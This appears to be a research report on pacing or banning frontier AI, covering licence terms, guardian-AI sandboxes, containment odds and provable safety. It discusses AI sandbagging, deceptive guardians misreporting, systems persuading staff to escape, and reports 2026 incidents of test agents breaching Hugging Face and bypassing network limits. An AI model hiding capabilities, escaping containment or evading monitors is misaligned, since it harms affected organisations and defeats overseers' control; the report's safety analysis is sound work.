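The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which came out in August 2026, goes into more detail. The group, which forecasts AI development, was responding to an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Its proposals would slow American companies without banning their research, but several could serve as terms of a licence. It suggests introducing them roughly in this order, and choosing between the second and the third:

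1. **Pause.** Companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, which leaves none for training better ones. They could still stockpile training data, and their engineers could still make models cheaper to run. The group sees this as a stopgap.
2. **Divide the computing power.** Companies spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors inside each company check the shares. The safety share starts at around 5%, so that little goes wrong if companies misuse it, and rises once the rules work.
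3. **Use only older models for AI research.** A model must have finished training at least nine months earlier before a company uses it to help develop AI. This delays the point at which an AI could sabotage the research or give the next model its own aims.
4. **Limit the risk.** Independent assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period will cause an existential catastrophe. The government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

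AI Futures Project prefers the fourth option if governments can carry it out well. It would let companies with good evidence of safety keep going and give the rest a reason to choose slower but safer methods.

However, the 1% figure depends on a race. In the group's example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and risk limits reduce this to about 40%. Three companies each running a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. That may be worth accepting if the alternative is 75%. But if a worldwide ban is holding, the alternative to a licensed project is to wait. A single project with a 1% monthly risk would have an 11% chance of causing a takeover in its first year, so a licence under a ban would need a much lower limit. AI Futures Project thinks keeping the risk even to 1% might be extremely difficult.

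### What a licence would have to fix

A workable licence would have to settle at least seven things. The chemical weapons and smallpox regimes offer a partial model for each.

| Term | Closest existing rule | What an AI licence must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted capability | No genetic engineering of smallpox | What the finished system may be able to do |
| Step size | WHO's permission for smallpox experiments | How far each new system may go beyond the last |
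| Containment | Maximum-containment laboratories; small reaction vessels | Network links, number of chips, staff access |
| Publication | WHO shares smallpox results with all states | What the public, the inspectors or nobody else may see |
| Outside evaluators | OPCW inspectors | Who appoints them, and how much they may examine |
| Stop rules | Quantity limits on chemicals | Which findings halt the work at once |
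| Revocation | Periodic reviews of the smallpox stocks | Who can end the licence, and what happens if states disagree |

Permitted capability and step size are difficult to enforce, because a limit on compute only roughly limits what the resulting model can do. A licence could limit the compute for each run and require pauses during training, so that evaluators could test the model before it got much better. The model or its developers might hide what it can do. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks and using other AIs to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Those methods may become less reliable as models become more capable.

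The project would have to agree on its stop rules before it needed them. AI Futures Project says companies should plan for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or a model caught trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. It also wants a named person to have the authority to withdraw a model that seems too risky. A licence could go further and require that person to act on a warning sign without waiting for proof of danger.

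The rule for ending the licence may matter most. The smallpox laboratories keep the virus until governments agree on a date to destroy it, so every disagreement prolongs the exemption. An AI licence could instead expire after each step unless governments renewed it. Finke describes proposals for a stronger version in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them can stop development by withholding its key. A single worried government could then halt a dangerous experiment, but a government that had fallen behind could also use its key to delay everybody else.

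### Alignment research that makes AI more capable

One objection to licensing is that a license to study alignment would in effect also let companies build more powerful AI. AI Futures Project expects most research to involve both, and doubts that a regulator could separate them, because companies know so much more about their own work. It proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do with the computing power set aside for safety. A company that used this computing power to improve its own products would then pay the full cost of the research but share the benefits with its competitors.

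Publishing research suits a market with several competing companies, but it would be dangerous under a worldwide ban because it could give capability advances to anyone trying to break the ban. Requiring publication can also make safety research less useful. AI Futures Project notes that companies might keep their best code and methods out of experiments they had to publish, and so study systems unlike the ones they use. It therefore suggests exceptions, such as for code that would reveal how a model works, with auditors checking what companies withhold.

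A licensed project could instead show its work only to inspectors, who would limit what it builds rather than judge its motives. If the licence caps what the finished system can do, it matters less whether a particular experiment was really about alignment. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but the cap limits only the system. The project might still discover a more efficient way to train AI, which would be useful to others even if the project never used it.

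### Theft of models and methods

A discovery of that kind could undermine the ban if it leaked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of 7.2. If a discovery with a similar effect leaked, people could use the draft's maximum of 10^24 operations to train a model that would otherwise take about 7 × 10^24. They might also be able to train it in smaller facilities that inspectors didn't watch.

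Thieves could take the trained model as well. According to Barnett and Scher, AI projects are far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They suspect that projects neglect the security of their methods even more. A method is also easier to steal, since an employee can remember it.

In reply, supporters of licensing can argue that one guarded project is easier to protect than many companies, and that a ban makes anything stolen from it less useful. Under the MIRI draft, nobody may keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility, so a thief would struggle to train a large model, although running a stolen one takes fewer chips. It would therefore be prudent to bar the project from building a more capable system until it had shown that it could protect the last one. AI Futures Project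 makes the related suggestion that the United States might even increase its eventual lead over China by slowing down while quickly improving security.

Security also conflicts with inspection. Governments will trust the project only if their own experts can inspect it closely, but any of those experts could be a spy. Inspectors could work inside the building and leave with only their conclusions, but other governments would then have to take these partly on trust.

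### Power and favourable findings

The licence holder would be the only organisation allowed to develop what might become the world's most powerful technology. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state, and this may make governments reluctant to create it. Barnett and Scher think central control of computing creates a major risk of authoritarianism. A ban that licensed no one would avoid at least the danger Finke describes.

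The project would also have a stake in its evaluators' findings. AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to conclude that their AI is safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A government might also influence the assessors, perhaps to punish a company it disliked, and it would be hard to prove that a judgement about risk was biased. Breaking a fixed rule on computing power would be much easier to detect.

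The smallpox committee shows how close a regulator can become to the people it oversees. Both laboratories have permanent representatives on the committee that reviews their research, and in 2021 five other members declared that they worked for government agencies. Their expertise is valuable, and there may be few people who have it but no connection to the research. Still, a laboratory has an interest in continuing its own work. An AI project with a monopoly could have an interest both in finding its own systems safe enough to continue and in finding that everyone else should still wait.

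Governments could reduce these conflicts by having the project run experiments and evaluators appointed by rival states test the results, with neither deciding whether to renew the licence. AI Futures Project proposes averaging several assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company, so that no company could gain by favouring a lenient assessor. Two licensed projects could also repeat each other's experiments, but that would give thieves a second target and might restart a race. Evaluators from a rival state would have good reason to look for faults, and perhaps to exaggerate them. Agreeing the criteria before each test would make bias in either direction easier to spot.

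### Who shows that the test is safe?

Suppose the project has good security and honest evaluators, and asks to train a system more capable than any before. Governments would want evidence that the experiment is safe. But if the only way to learn whether containment works on such a system is to try it, that trial would need a licence too, and so would any trial meant to justify it.

Independent assessors would not solve this by themselves. AI Futures Project points out that they too would have to judge the risk by estimating how a new system will behave before it exists. The group also notes that a risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains no numerical estimates of this kind.

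One reply is that running a test safely requires less than building a safe system. The biologists at Asilomar did not know whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, but they could prepare as if it were. Similarly, inspectors can confirm that an AI laboratory has no outside network connection and that its power cut-off works. They can also hire people to attack the building, or instruct permitted models to try to escape. But these checks would not show that the laboratory could hold an AI much more capable than the people and models used to test it. Such an AI might find a weakness they had missed or persuade a staff member to help it.

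Small steps offer a better reply, because the chain of evidence can start with existing models. Researchers have already studied these models and can use what they know to justify testing something slightly more capable. The results of that test can help to justify the next. The reasoning resembles a mathematical proof by induction, which shows that a claim is true in the first case and that if it is true in any case, it is also true in the next. Existing models are the first case, but nobody has shown that success at one level of capability makes a test at the next level safe.

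A simplified calculation shows how much small steps might help. Suppose that going straight to the target system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe because the system surprises its overseers. Suppose also that this risk grows with the square of the step's size, so a step one-tenth as large is a hundred times safer. Finally, every test has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe through an ordinary mistake, such as a badly configured network, however small the step. With *n* equal steps, the total risk is approximately

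0.002*n* + 0.2/*n*.

| Number of steps | Risk from surprises | Risk from ordinary mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% | About 20% |
| 5 | 4% | 1% | About 5% |
| 10 | 2% | 2% | About 4% |
| 20 | 1% | 4% | About 5% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 10% | About 10% |

Taking ten steps is best, and reduces the risk to about a fifth of what it would be in a single step. Beyond ten steps, the extra chances for ordinary mistakes outweigh the benefit of smaller surprises. Governments willing to accept a 5% risk could license the project, but those willing to accept only 1% could not, however many steps it took. To get the total risk down to 1%, the project would have to cut the risk of an ordinary mistake to one in 8,000 per test and take 40 steps. That may be hard to achieve, given that AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

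The calculation also relies on small steps being disproportionately safe. If the risk from surprises were proportional to the size of the step, ten steps would have a 2% risk each, and splitting up the work would not reduce the total risk. Small steps also help little if a dangerous ability appears suddenly, because most of the danger then comes from whichever step produces it.

A cautious project might therefore stop partway, once its evaluators could no longer say that a containment failure would be survivable. The ban would stay in place, but the project's results would not have to be extrapolated as far as results from permitted systems.

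## Could a guardian AI host the research in a sandbox?

An overseer more capable than human evaluators might be able to keep testing after they had to stop. If a guardian AI already enforced the ban, it could also run the laboratory and build forbidden systems in a sandbox that people could not secure by themselves.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known design for a guardian is the "AI Nanny". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argues that people can't stop technology from advancing, that it will let small groups do more and more damage, and that governments are too slow to watch them all. He also thinks nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably be good for people. He therefore suggests first building a mildly superhuman one, about as far above humans as humans are above apes, to keep the world safe while people work on the harder problem.

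The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would choose the actions that it calculated would best serve its programmed goals:

- to avoid changing those goals;
- to avoid raising its own intelligence quickly;
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
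- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.

This list contains the bootstrapping problem. The Nanny must hand over control to a more intelligent AI, so somebody has to build one. But that AI is also the technology most likely to threaten the Nanny, which would have reason to prevent its construction. Goertzel expects two centuries of research under the Nanny's protection to teach people much more about what is possible. He does not say where anyone could safely build the successor as part of that research.

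Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, describes two versions of an AI Nanny. One blocks the singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) forever, and the other delays it until people better understand how to make it go well. Only the second has a condition for giving up control. Goertzel sets the delay at 200 years but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they had not solved it after 200, they could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition.

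### How a guardian could run the laboratory

A sandbox could resolve this conflict. Researchers would send the guardian a design and a training method. The guardian would build the system in a sealed data centre, using robots instead of staff, and let it act in a simulated world. The guardian would monitor the system's behaviour and internal workings, stop it at any danger sign the researchers had listed in advance, and report the results to the researchers, who would revise their method and try again. The ban would forbid the target system everywhere except in the sandbox, so premise 3 would be false.

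This laboratory would have some advantages over a licensed human project. It would have no employees for a spy to bribe or the system to persuade. The guardian could read the system's records as quickly as the system produced them. A thief who stole a copy would struggle to find a computer to run it on, because the guardian would also be watching computers outside the laboratory.

### Simulated worlds

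In an essay first published in 2010, the philosopher Chalmers (2016) considered an ideal he called the "leakproof singularity". Developers would create AIs in a simulated world whose laws kept anything done inside it from affecting anything outside. The AIs could design better AIs there, generation after generation, while people watched to see whether they were benign.

He concluded that nobody could achieve this. People must observe a simulated world to get any use from it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. People also control the exit, so an AI that can talk to them can try to persuade them to open it, for example by describing the diseases it would cure. An AI that has read human writing may not need to talk, because it can work out how its observers think, then act in whatever way will lead them to release it. Designers would therefore have to stop information from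 getting in as well as out. Even if they kept out every human text, a superintelligence might notice some quirk that revealed their existence, or plan for the possibility that they existed.

Chalmers still recommends confining early systems to simulated worlds, where he thinks people could observe them for a while without losing control. If the systems turned out badly, people could leave them in isolation. He hesitates to recommend switching them off, because that would be a form of genocide if they were conscious, and suggests slowing the simulation down instead. If they turned out well, people could remove the barriers gradually, first allowing limited communication and later giving the AIs bodies and access to their own code.

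A guardian would change part of this argument, because a system that could talk its way past a human observer would have to fool the guardian instead. The guardian could also tell people only whether the system had passed, giving the system very little chance to influence them.

*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a later proposal by a supporter of pausing AI, describes such a world in more detail. The author calls it a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, after a 2022 post titled *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. It is meant to give researchers as many attempts as they need, since they could restart the world after a failure.

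The AI would grow up with roughly medieval technology and read only texts suited to that world, so it would never have heard of computers. People would play characters who gave it orders, and would see whether it still obeyed once it was more powerful than they were. An AI might behave well because it expected a god to judge it, so the proposal includes a draft scripture from a creator who never interferes and promises no afterlife. An AI that passed would design a slightly more intelligent one, which researchers would test in a fresh copy of the world.

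The plan fits current AI poorly because today's leading models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they already know about computers, AI and safety tests. Researchers could put only a different kind of AI in the simbox, one that had never read about these subjects, and its good behaviour might not transfer to the models people want to use. The author admits that the project might not produce enough replacement text to make this AI intelligent.

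The author expects obedience to carry over to the real world, because doing what someone wants seems not to depend on physics or scenery. But on release, the AI would unavoidably learn that its world was a test and that the testers had shut down its predecessors. The author worries that it might want revenge, and proposes having human characters mistreat AIs in the simbox to see how the AIs react. The author acknowledges that this raises an ethical problem if the AIs can suffer.

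A guardian with enough computing power could test the AI before release by letting it out into a second simulated world that looked like the real one and watching what it did. An AI that had been through this once would have reason to suspect that every later world was another test. After its real release, it might behave well only because it was still unsure whether the world was real, and nobody would know what it would do once it became sure.

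Designers could also try to remove an AI's reason to escape. Suppose the AI cares only about its reward for a single session, and the guardian settles that reward before opening the room. Nothing the AI does to the outside world can then increase its reward. But people want a superintelligence for long projects in the outside world, so studying such a short-sighted AI would teach them little about how to align one.

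### The guardian dilemma

All of this requires a guardian that people can trust. If they have aligned an AI capable enough to police the world, at least one alignment method has worked on a very capable system, so they must have had some of the evidence they needed before any sandbox existed. That weakens premise 2. If they have not aligned it, an unsafe system already enforces the ban, and the guardian is much more dangerous than anything in its sandbox.

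People's knowledge of the guardian matters as well as its safety.

| | People have good evidence about the guardian | People are guessing |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe | One known alignment success, so premise 2 is weaker | The sandbox may work, but nobody has good reason to believe its reports |
| It is unsafe | They should not switch it on | The ban and the sandbox both depend on an unsafe system |

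If people can only guess whether the guardian is trustworthy, switching it on is the kind of untested step the ban was meant to prevent. If they guess correctly, every report from the sandbox may be true, but governments will still lack the evidence they want before lifting the ban.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that later became MIRI, suggested in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", one that reliably keeps goals that are good for people. The Nanny's goals support this claim. One is to avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them. To do that, an AI must understand what people want in situations they have never considered, and act on that understanding when nobody is strong enough to correct it. That is very close to this report's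 definition of alignment. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on a LessWrong post by Althaus (2011), *LINK*, thought a Nanny seemed even harder than Friendly AI, because its designers would face the usual difficulties and also have to specify a particular wish.

Goertzel thinks the opposite. He thinks the hardest problem is making an AI keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself to become far more intelligent, and that the Nanny's designers avoid this problem by forbidding such redesign. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* agreed that a Nanny would probably take less understanding to build, but rejected Goertzel's certainty that he could design one that worked.

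Others would limit the guardian further. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe the Nanny as an AI that controls other AIs worldwide but does not improve itself. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's version would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for the safest and simplest AI that could do the job. One candidate is an upload, a working digital copy of a human brain. Chalmers expects uploads to share the basic values of the people they were copied from, including flaws that are at least familiar.

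If a digital copy of a careful person guarded the world well, that would reveal almost nothing about whether developers can train good values into an AI that was never human. Similarly, a guardian that is safe because it never improves itself provides little evidence about a system that does. The more a guardian's safety depends on its special limits, the less it shows about the target system. So a limited guardian can avoid the dilemma, but it barely affects premise 2. This is also the best case for the sandbox, because people would have a guardian they could trust and would still need to learn how to align anything else.

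The guardian AI, or Nanny, would have to be ready in time. In *The Singularity*, a reply to Goertzel and other commentators, Chalmers points out that a Nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time anyone finishes one, somebody else will probably have an ordinary AI one level above it. He thinks an enormous joint project might avoid this, but he doubts that governments could coordinate one, and a single breakaway group could ruin it.

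A ban run by people could hold back competitors while the project worked, but the project would need a licence to build an AI meant to control every country. Turchin and colleagues warn that planning to use the first powerful AI to take over the world gives people a motive to militarise AI, and a government outside the project might see little difference between the guardian and a weapon.

### How strong a system could the guardian contain?

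A critic asked how the Nanny would notice and stop a technology smarter than itself. Goertzel answered by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison may be fair for secret human projects, since the Nanny is more intelligent than the people running them. It fails in the sandbox once researchers want to test a system at least as intelligent as the Nanny.

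On the Elo scale from Engels and colleagues' oversight games, each further 400 points of advantage makes losing about ten times rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that the sealed building, the off switch and access to the system's internals together add 800 points to the guardian's rating.

| Ability of the system under test | Chance that it escapes in one test | Chance of at least one escape in 100 tests |
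|---|---|---|
| 400 points below the guardian | 0.1% | 10% |
| Equal to the guardian | 1% | 63% |
| 400 points above the guardian | 9% | Almost certain |

The guardian can therefore run long programmes of tests only on systems well below its own level, unless its physical advantages are very large. These tests would still be useful, because a mildly superhuman guardian could probably contain systems that human laboratories could not, and the results would not have to be extrapolated as far. But the successor in Goertzel's plan must be more intelligent than the Nanny, and the Nanny is not allowed to raise its own intelligence quickly to keep up.

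Slowing down the simulation, as Chalmers suggests, would give the guardian more time to study each move the system makes. At a thousandth of normal speed, the guardian would have a thousand times as long. But the system would experience less than nine hours in a year, and about ten weeks in the Nanny's entire 200 years. That might be enough time to test how the system answers questions, but it is far too little to find out how it behaves over years of independent work.

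A slightly stronger system that passed the guardian's tests could also be promoted to guardian and test one stronger still. Chalmers describes a similar "cautious intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AIs is strongly averse to creating the next until people have studied the current one and decided to go on. He considers this very far from foolproof. Each promotion would also transfer control of the world, so wrongly passing one unsafe system could put it in charge of the ban and every later test.

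### What sandboxes let out in 2026

Current AIs have already escaped from weaker sandboxes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI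 pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

Some of these failures came from ordinary mistakes. A guardian that constantly checked every setting might prevent most of them, so they are only weak evidence about how well its sandbox would work. They are stronger evidence about why a system might leave its sandbox. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. A system with no desire for freedom may still leave because something outside would help with its task.

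People were also slow to find out. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A more capable system might do damage before anyone noticed. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many similar tests stayed contained.

Simulated targets have also let testers find a serious fault without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. However, a system that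 recognised the simulation could have hidden the fault, and under a worldwide ban, any system that had read about the ban would expect to start in a sandbox.

### Who checks the guardian?

Even if nothing escapes, people will know only what the guardian reports about the tests. A report of only "pass" or "fail" protects them from persuasion but gives them nothing to check. A full record would let them check some of the guardian's reasoning, but they might not understand much of the record, and it could carry messages from the system under test.

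Researchers could test the guardian by secretly giving it, say, 20 systems that they had trained to misbehave. Catching all 20 would be encouraging, but a guardian that missed 14% of such systems would still do so about one time in twenty. Ruling out a 1% miss rate with the same confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. The planted systems would also be much weaker than the ones for which the guardian was needed, because researchers could plant only systems they could build themselves. A deceptive guardian could also identify the planted systems and report those correctly.

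The people who built the guardian might be dishonest too. Goertzel considers the worry that they would secretly program it to obey only them, in which case its reports could serve their interests. He thinks an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely.

The guardian might also have its own reasons to misreport. Goertzel sees no reason for an AI to become power-hungry, and regards the saying that power corrupts as a claim about human psychology. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that AIs with almost any goals will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this applies to AIs competing with others of similar ability, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone got past its defences or it met alien minds. The sandbox would add another exception, because its purpose is to build a competitor.

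The Nanny could resist a successor without changing its goals, since one of them is to prevent technologies that threaten the rest. If it gave that goal too much weight, it could fail every candidate, and people could not tell whether it was too strict or the research had made no progress. A guardian that had hidden bad aims from people might instead pass a system that shared those aims, and the damage could be permanent.

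An honest guardian could also reasonably recommend that people never release anything. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks people should keep such an AI confined even if they have reason to think it benign. Chalmers doubts this, because somebody will probably produce an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better for the first one to be benign. A guardian that reliably stopped everyone else from producing one would remove that reason. People might then prefer to keep superintelligent systems in the sandbox and use only their results, and the ban on releasing them would never end.

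Goertzel's deadline is meant to stop the guardian from staying in power indefinitely. After 200 years, the guardian must hand control to a more intelligent AI, whatever it has reported. But the deadline would apply even if no such AI had passed a test.

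## Could theory alone show that a banned system would be safe?

A mathematical proof of safety could make a sandbox unnecessary. If researchers proved that any AI of a certain design would be safe, governments could lift the ban for that design before anyone had built it, and premise 2 would be false. Engineers do something similar when they calculate whether a bridge will stand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers developed that theory while people kept building bridges, whereas under a ban alignment theorists could study only AI systems less advanced than the banned ones.

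To replace a test, a theory has to justify a safety claim about a system that does not exist yet. The claim must cover whatever developers eventually build, and it must address the harms people fear rather than some property that is easier to prove. People must also be able to check the theory's assumptions without building the system, because otherwise the theory would still depend on evidence that the ban prevents them from gathering.

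Finke suggests that an agreement could make relaxing its limits depend on progress in theory. Governments might draw up a list of unsolved mathematical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in pure mathematics, and raise the compute limit once researchers had solved them. Everyone could agree on whether a problem was solved. But people who had never seen a superintelligence would have to write the list, and if they left out something important, solving every problem on it would not make the next system safe.

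### What three research programmes could prove

Agent foundations, which MIRI made its main focus in 2013, is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. Its researchers ask, for example, how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced one result, Andrew Critch's extension of Löb's theorem. The original theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, it can also prove the statement. This applies to games between computer programs that can read each other's code, where each program gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. If each program cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will, the theorem implies that they both cooperate. Critch showed that they can still do so when they can search only through proofs of limited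 length, as real computers must.

A theorem like this holds for every program of the right form, however capable, so nobody has to build a superintelligence to prove it. But it is hard to know whether a real superintelligence would have that form. Nobody has shown that today's trained models reason like idealised agents. Developers could therefore learn from agent foundations what a safe design needs, or that some design cannot work, but someone would still have to show that the finished system fits the theory.

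The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, works on trained networks instead. It wants to explain a network's behaviour formally enough to estimate how often the network would do something terrible, including on untried inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 10,000. If nothing in the network links the signals, the model should misbehave on about one input in 100 million. To support the same claim by testing, researchers would need to try about 300 million random inputs without seeing any misbehaviour. If someone later finds a link between the signals, researchers revise the estimate.

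This method works on the network itself, so researchers can't apply it to a system before someone trains it. They could develop the method on permitted systems during a ban, then use it to inspect a new model before letting it act. They would still need a licence to train the model, but they could avoid much of the danger of running it to see what happens.

The third programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

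Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, explain why this could work even for a system much more intelligent than people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and people can easily check a proof even if they could never have found it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. An untrustworthy superintelligence could therefore submit a plan and a proof that the plan was safe, and people would need to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification.

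This is a better answer to premise 2 than a theorem about idealised agents, because it doesn't depend on how the superintelligence works internally. But it still needs containment, because it works only if the system cannot affect the world except through outputs that the verifier has approved. It also falls short of alignment, because the system is safe only while the verifier checks it. Such a system might meet the standard in the Statement on Superintelligence, which is only that development be safe and controllable, but it would not satisfy a government that demanded proof of alignment.

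| Programme | What it could provide before the target system exists | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Theorems about every agent of a given form | Evidence that the real system has that form |
| Formal explanations of networks | A method for estimating rare failures | The trained network to use it on |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A verifier that rejects outputs without a safety proof | A world model and specification good enough to rely on |

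### A correct proof about the wrong floor

Suppose engineers want to prove that a hospital robot will never hit a person standing in a corridor. The robot travels at 2 metres per second, sees people 1 metre ahead, and brakes immediately, slowing by 4 metres per second every second. An object moving at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Here that is 0.5 metres, so the robot always stops half a metre short of the person.

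Then a cleaner mops the floor, which the proof assumed was dry, and the robot can slow by only 1.5 metres per second each second. It now needs 1.33 metres to stop and hits the person at 1 metre per second, even though the proof contains no mistake.

If the engineers had allowed for any braking rate above 1, they could have proved the robot safe only at speeds up to about 1.4 metres per second. The stronger guarantee would have required a slower robot. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution in world models, but it deals only with uncertainties that somebody thought of and would not help if a child ran out of a doorway.

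Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. One such hardware weakness, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data in one row of memory by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps its contents. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware, so that chips provably meet their specifications and refuse to run code that comes without a proof.

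*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require an AI to stay within those limits. This seems reasonable, but they also point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

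People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a highly accurate and understandable model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person. If verifying a superintelligence needed such a model, the ban might forbid the verifier too. They propose a world model that includes a wide range of possible human behaviour without predicting which will occur. The AI's plan would then have to be safe in every case. But an AI whose answers had to be harmless whatever people did with them could hardly explain basic chemistry.

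They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which it could do only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. But under a ban, the superintelligence might be able to build such a model while the people checking it could not.

An AI might search for gaps in a safety proof. If the specification measures harm imperfectly, a system looking for the most effective plan may find one that meets the specification but still causes harm. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that specifications may need to be highly accurate for systems that are good at planning. Even "never give harmful advice" would need a definition of harm and a way to trace the consequences of each piece of advice.

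They offer a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, people's confidence in a proof covering *n* steps should be at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, that is 99.9% after a thousand steps but only 37% after a million. For 99% confidence over a million steps, the chance of error at each step would have to be about one in 100 million. The formula gives a minimum, since not every error would cause harm. But somebody has to estimate ε, and the estimate must hold in whatever unfamiliar situations the superintelligence creates.

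### What the programmes have produced

MIRI's history doesn't clearly show that alignment theory stalls when researchers have no powerful models to study, though critics of a pause sometimes cite it as evidence of this. In 2020, MIRI reported that Soares, then its executive director, thought a research push had "largely failed", but he was referring to a mostly engineering-based programme that began in 2017. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the programme's aims, which included finding new foundations for optimisation and kinds of cognition that people could easily understand.

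Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. MIRI counted Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's Infra-Bayesianism among its most interesting public work of 2020. Infra-Bayesianism concerns how an agent should learn and make decisions when it may be unable to represent the truth in full. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by Kosoy as a possible source of methods for cautious world models. The field has produced mathematics that others may be able to use, but no design for a superintelligence that anyone could certify.

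MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explained why the organization had made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI judged that nobody, including its own researchers, had made much progress on alignment compared with what was needed, and that most of the field was avoiding the central difficulties. It had also lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. In a late 2024 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of its communications team said MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

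MIRI changed direction largely because it expected to run out of time. In autumn 2023, it polled most of its researchers, whose median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence. A ban lasting fifty years would remove much of that pressure, so the change of direction is weaker evidence about what theorists could achieve under a ban. It is still a bad sign that MIRI's researchers had made so little progress, by their own standards, after working on the problem for so long.

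A commenter on the update defended further theoretical work. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. Alignment might look equally hopeless until somebody finds the right concepts.

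With so few attempts, it is hard to conclude that the problem is insoluble, but there is also little reason to expect success. The example from physics gives limited support for relying on theory without experiments, because Einstein had the results of many experiments on light and electricity to explain. Alignment theorists would have results from permitted systems, but those might not include the phenomena that most needed explaining.

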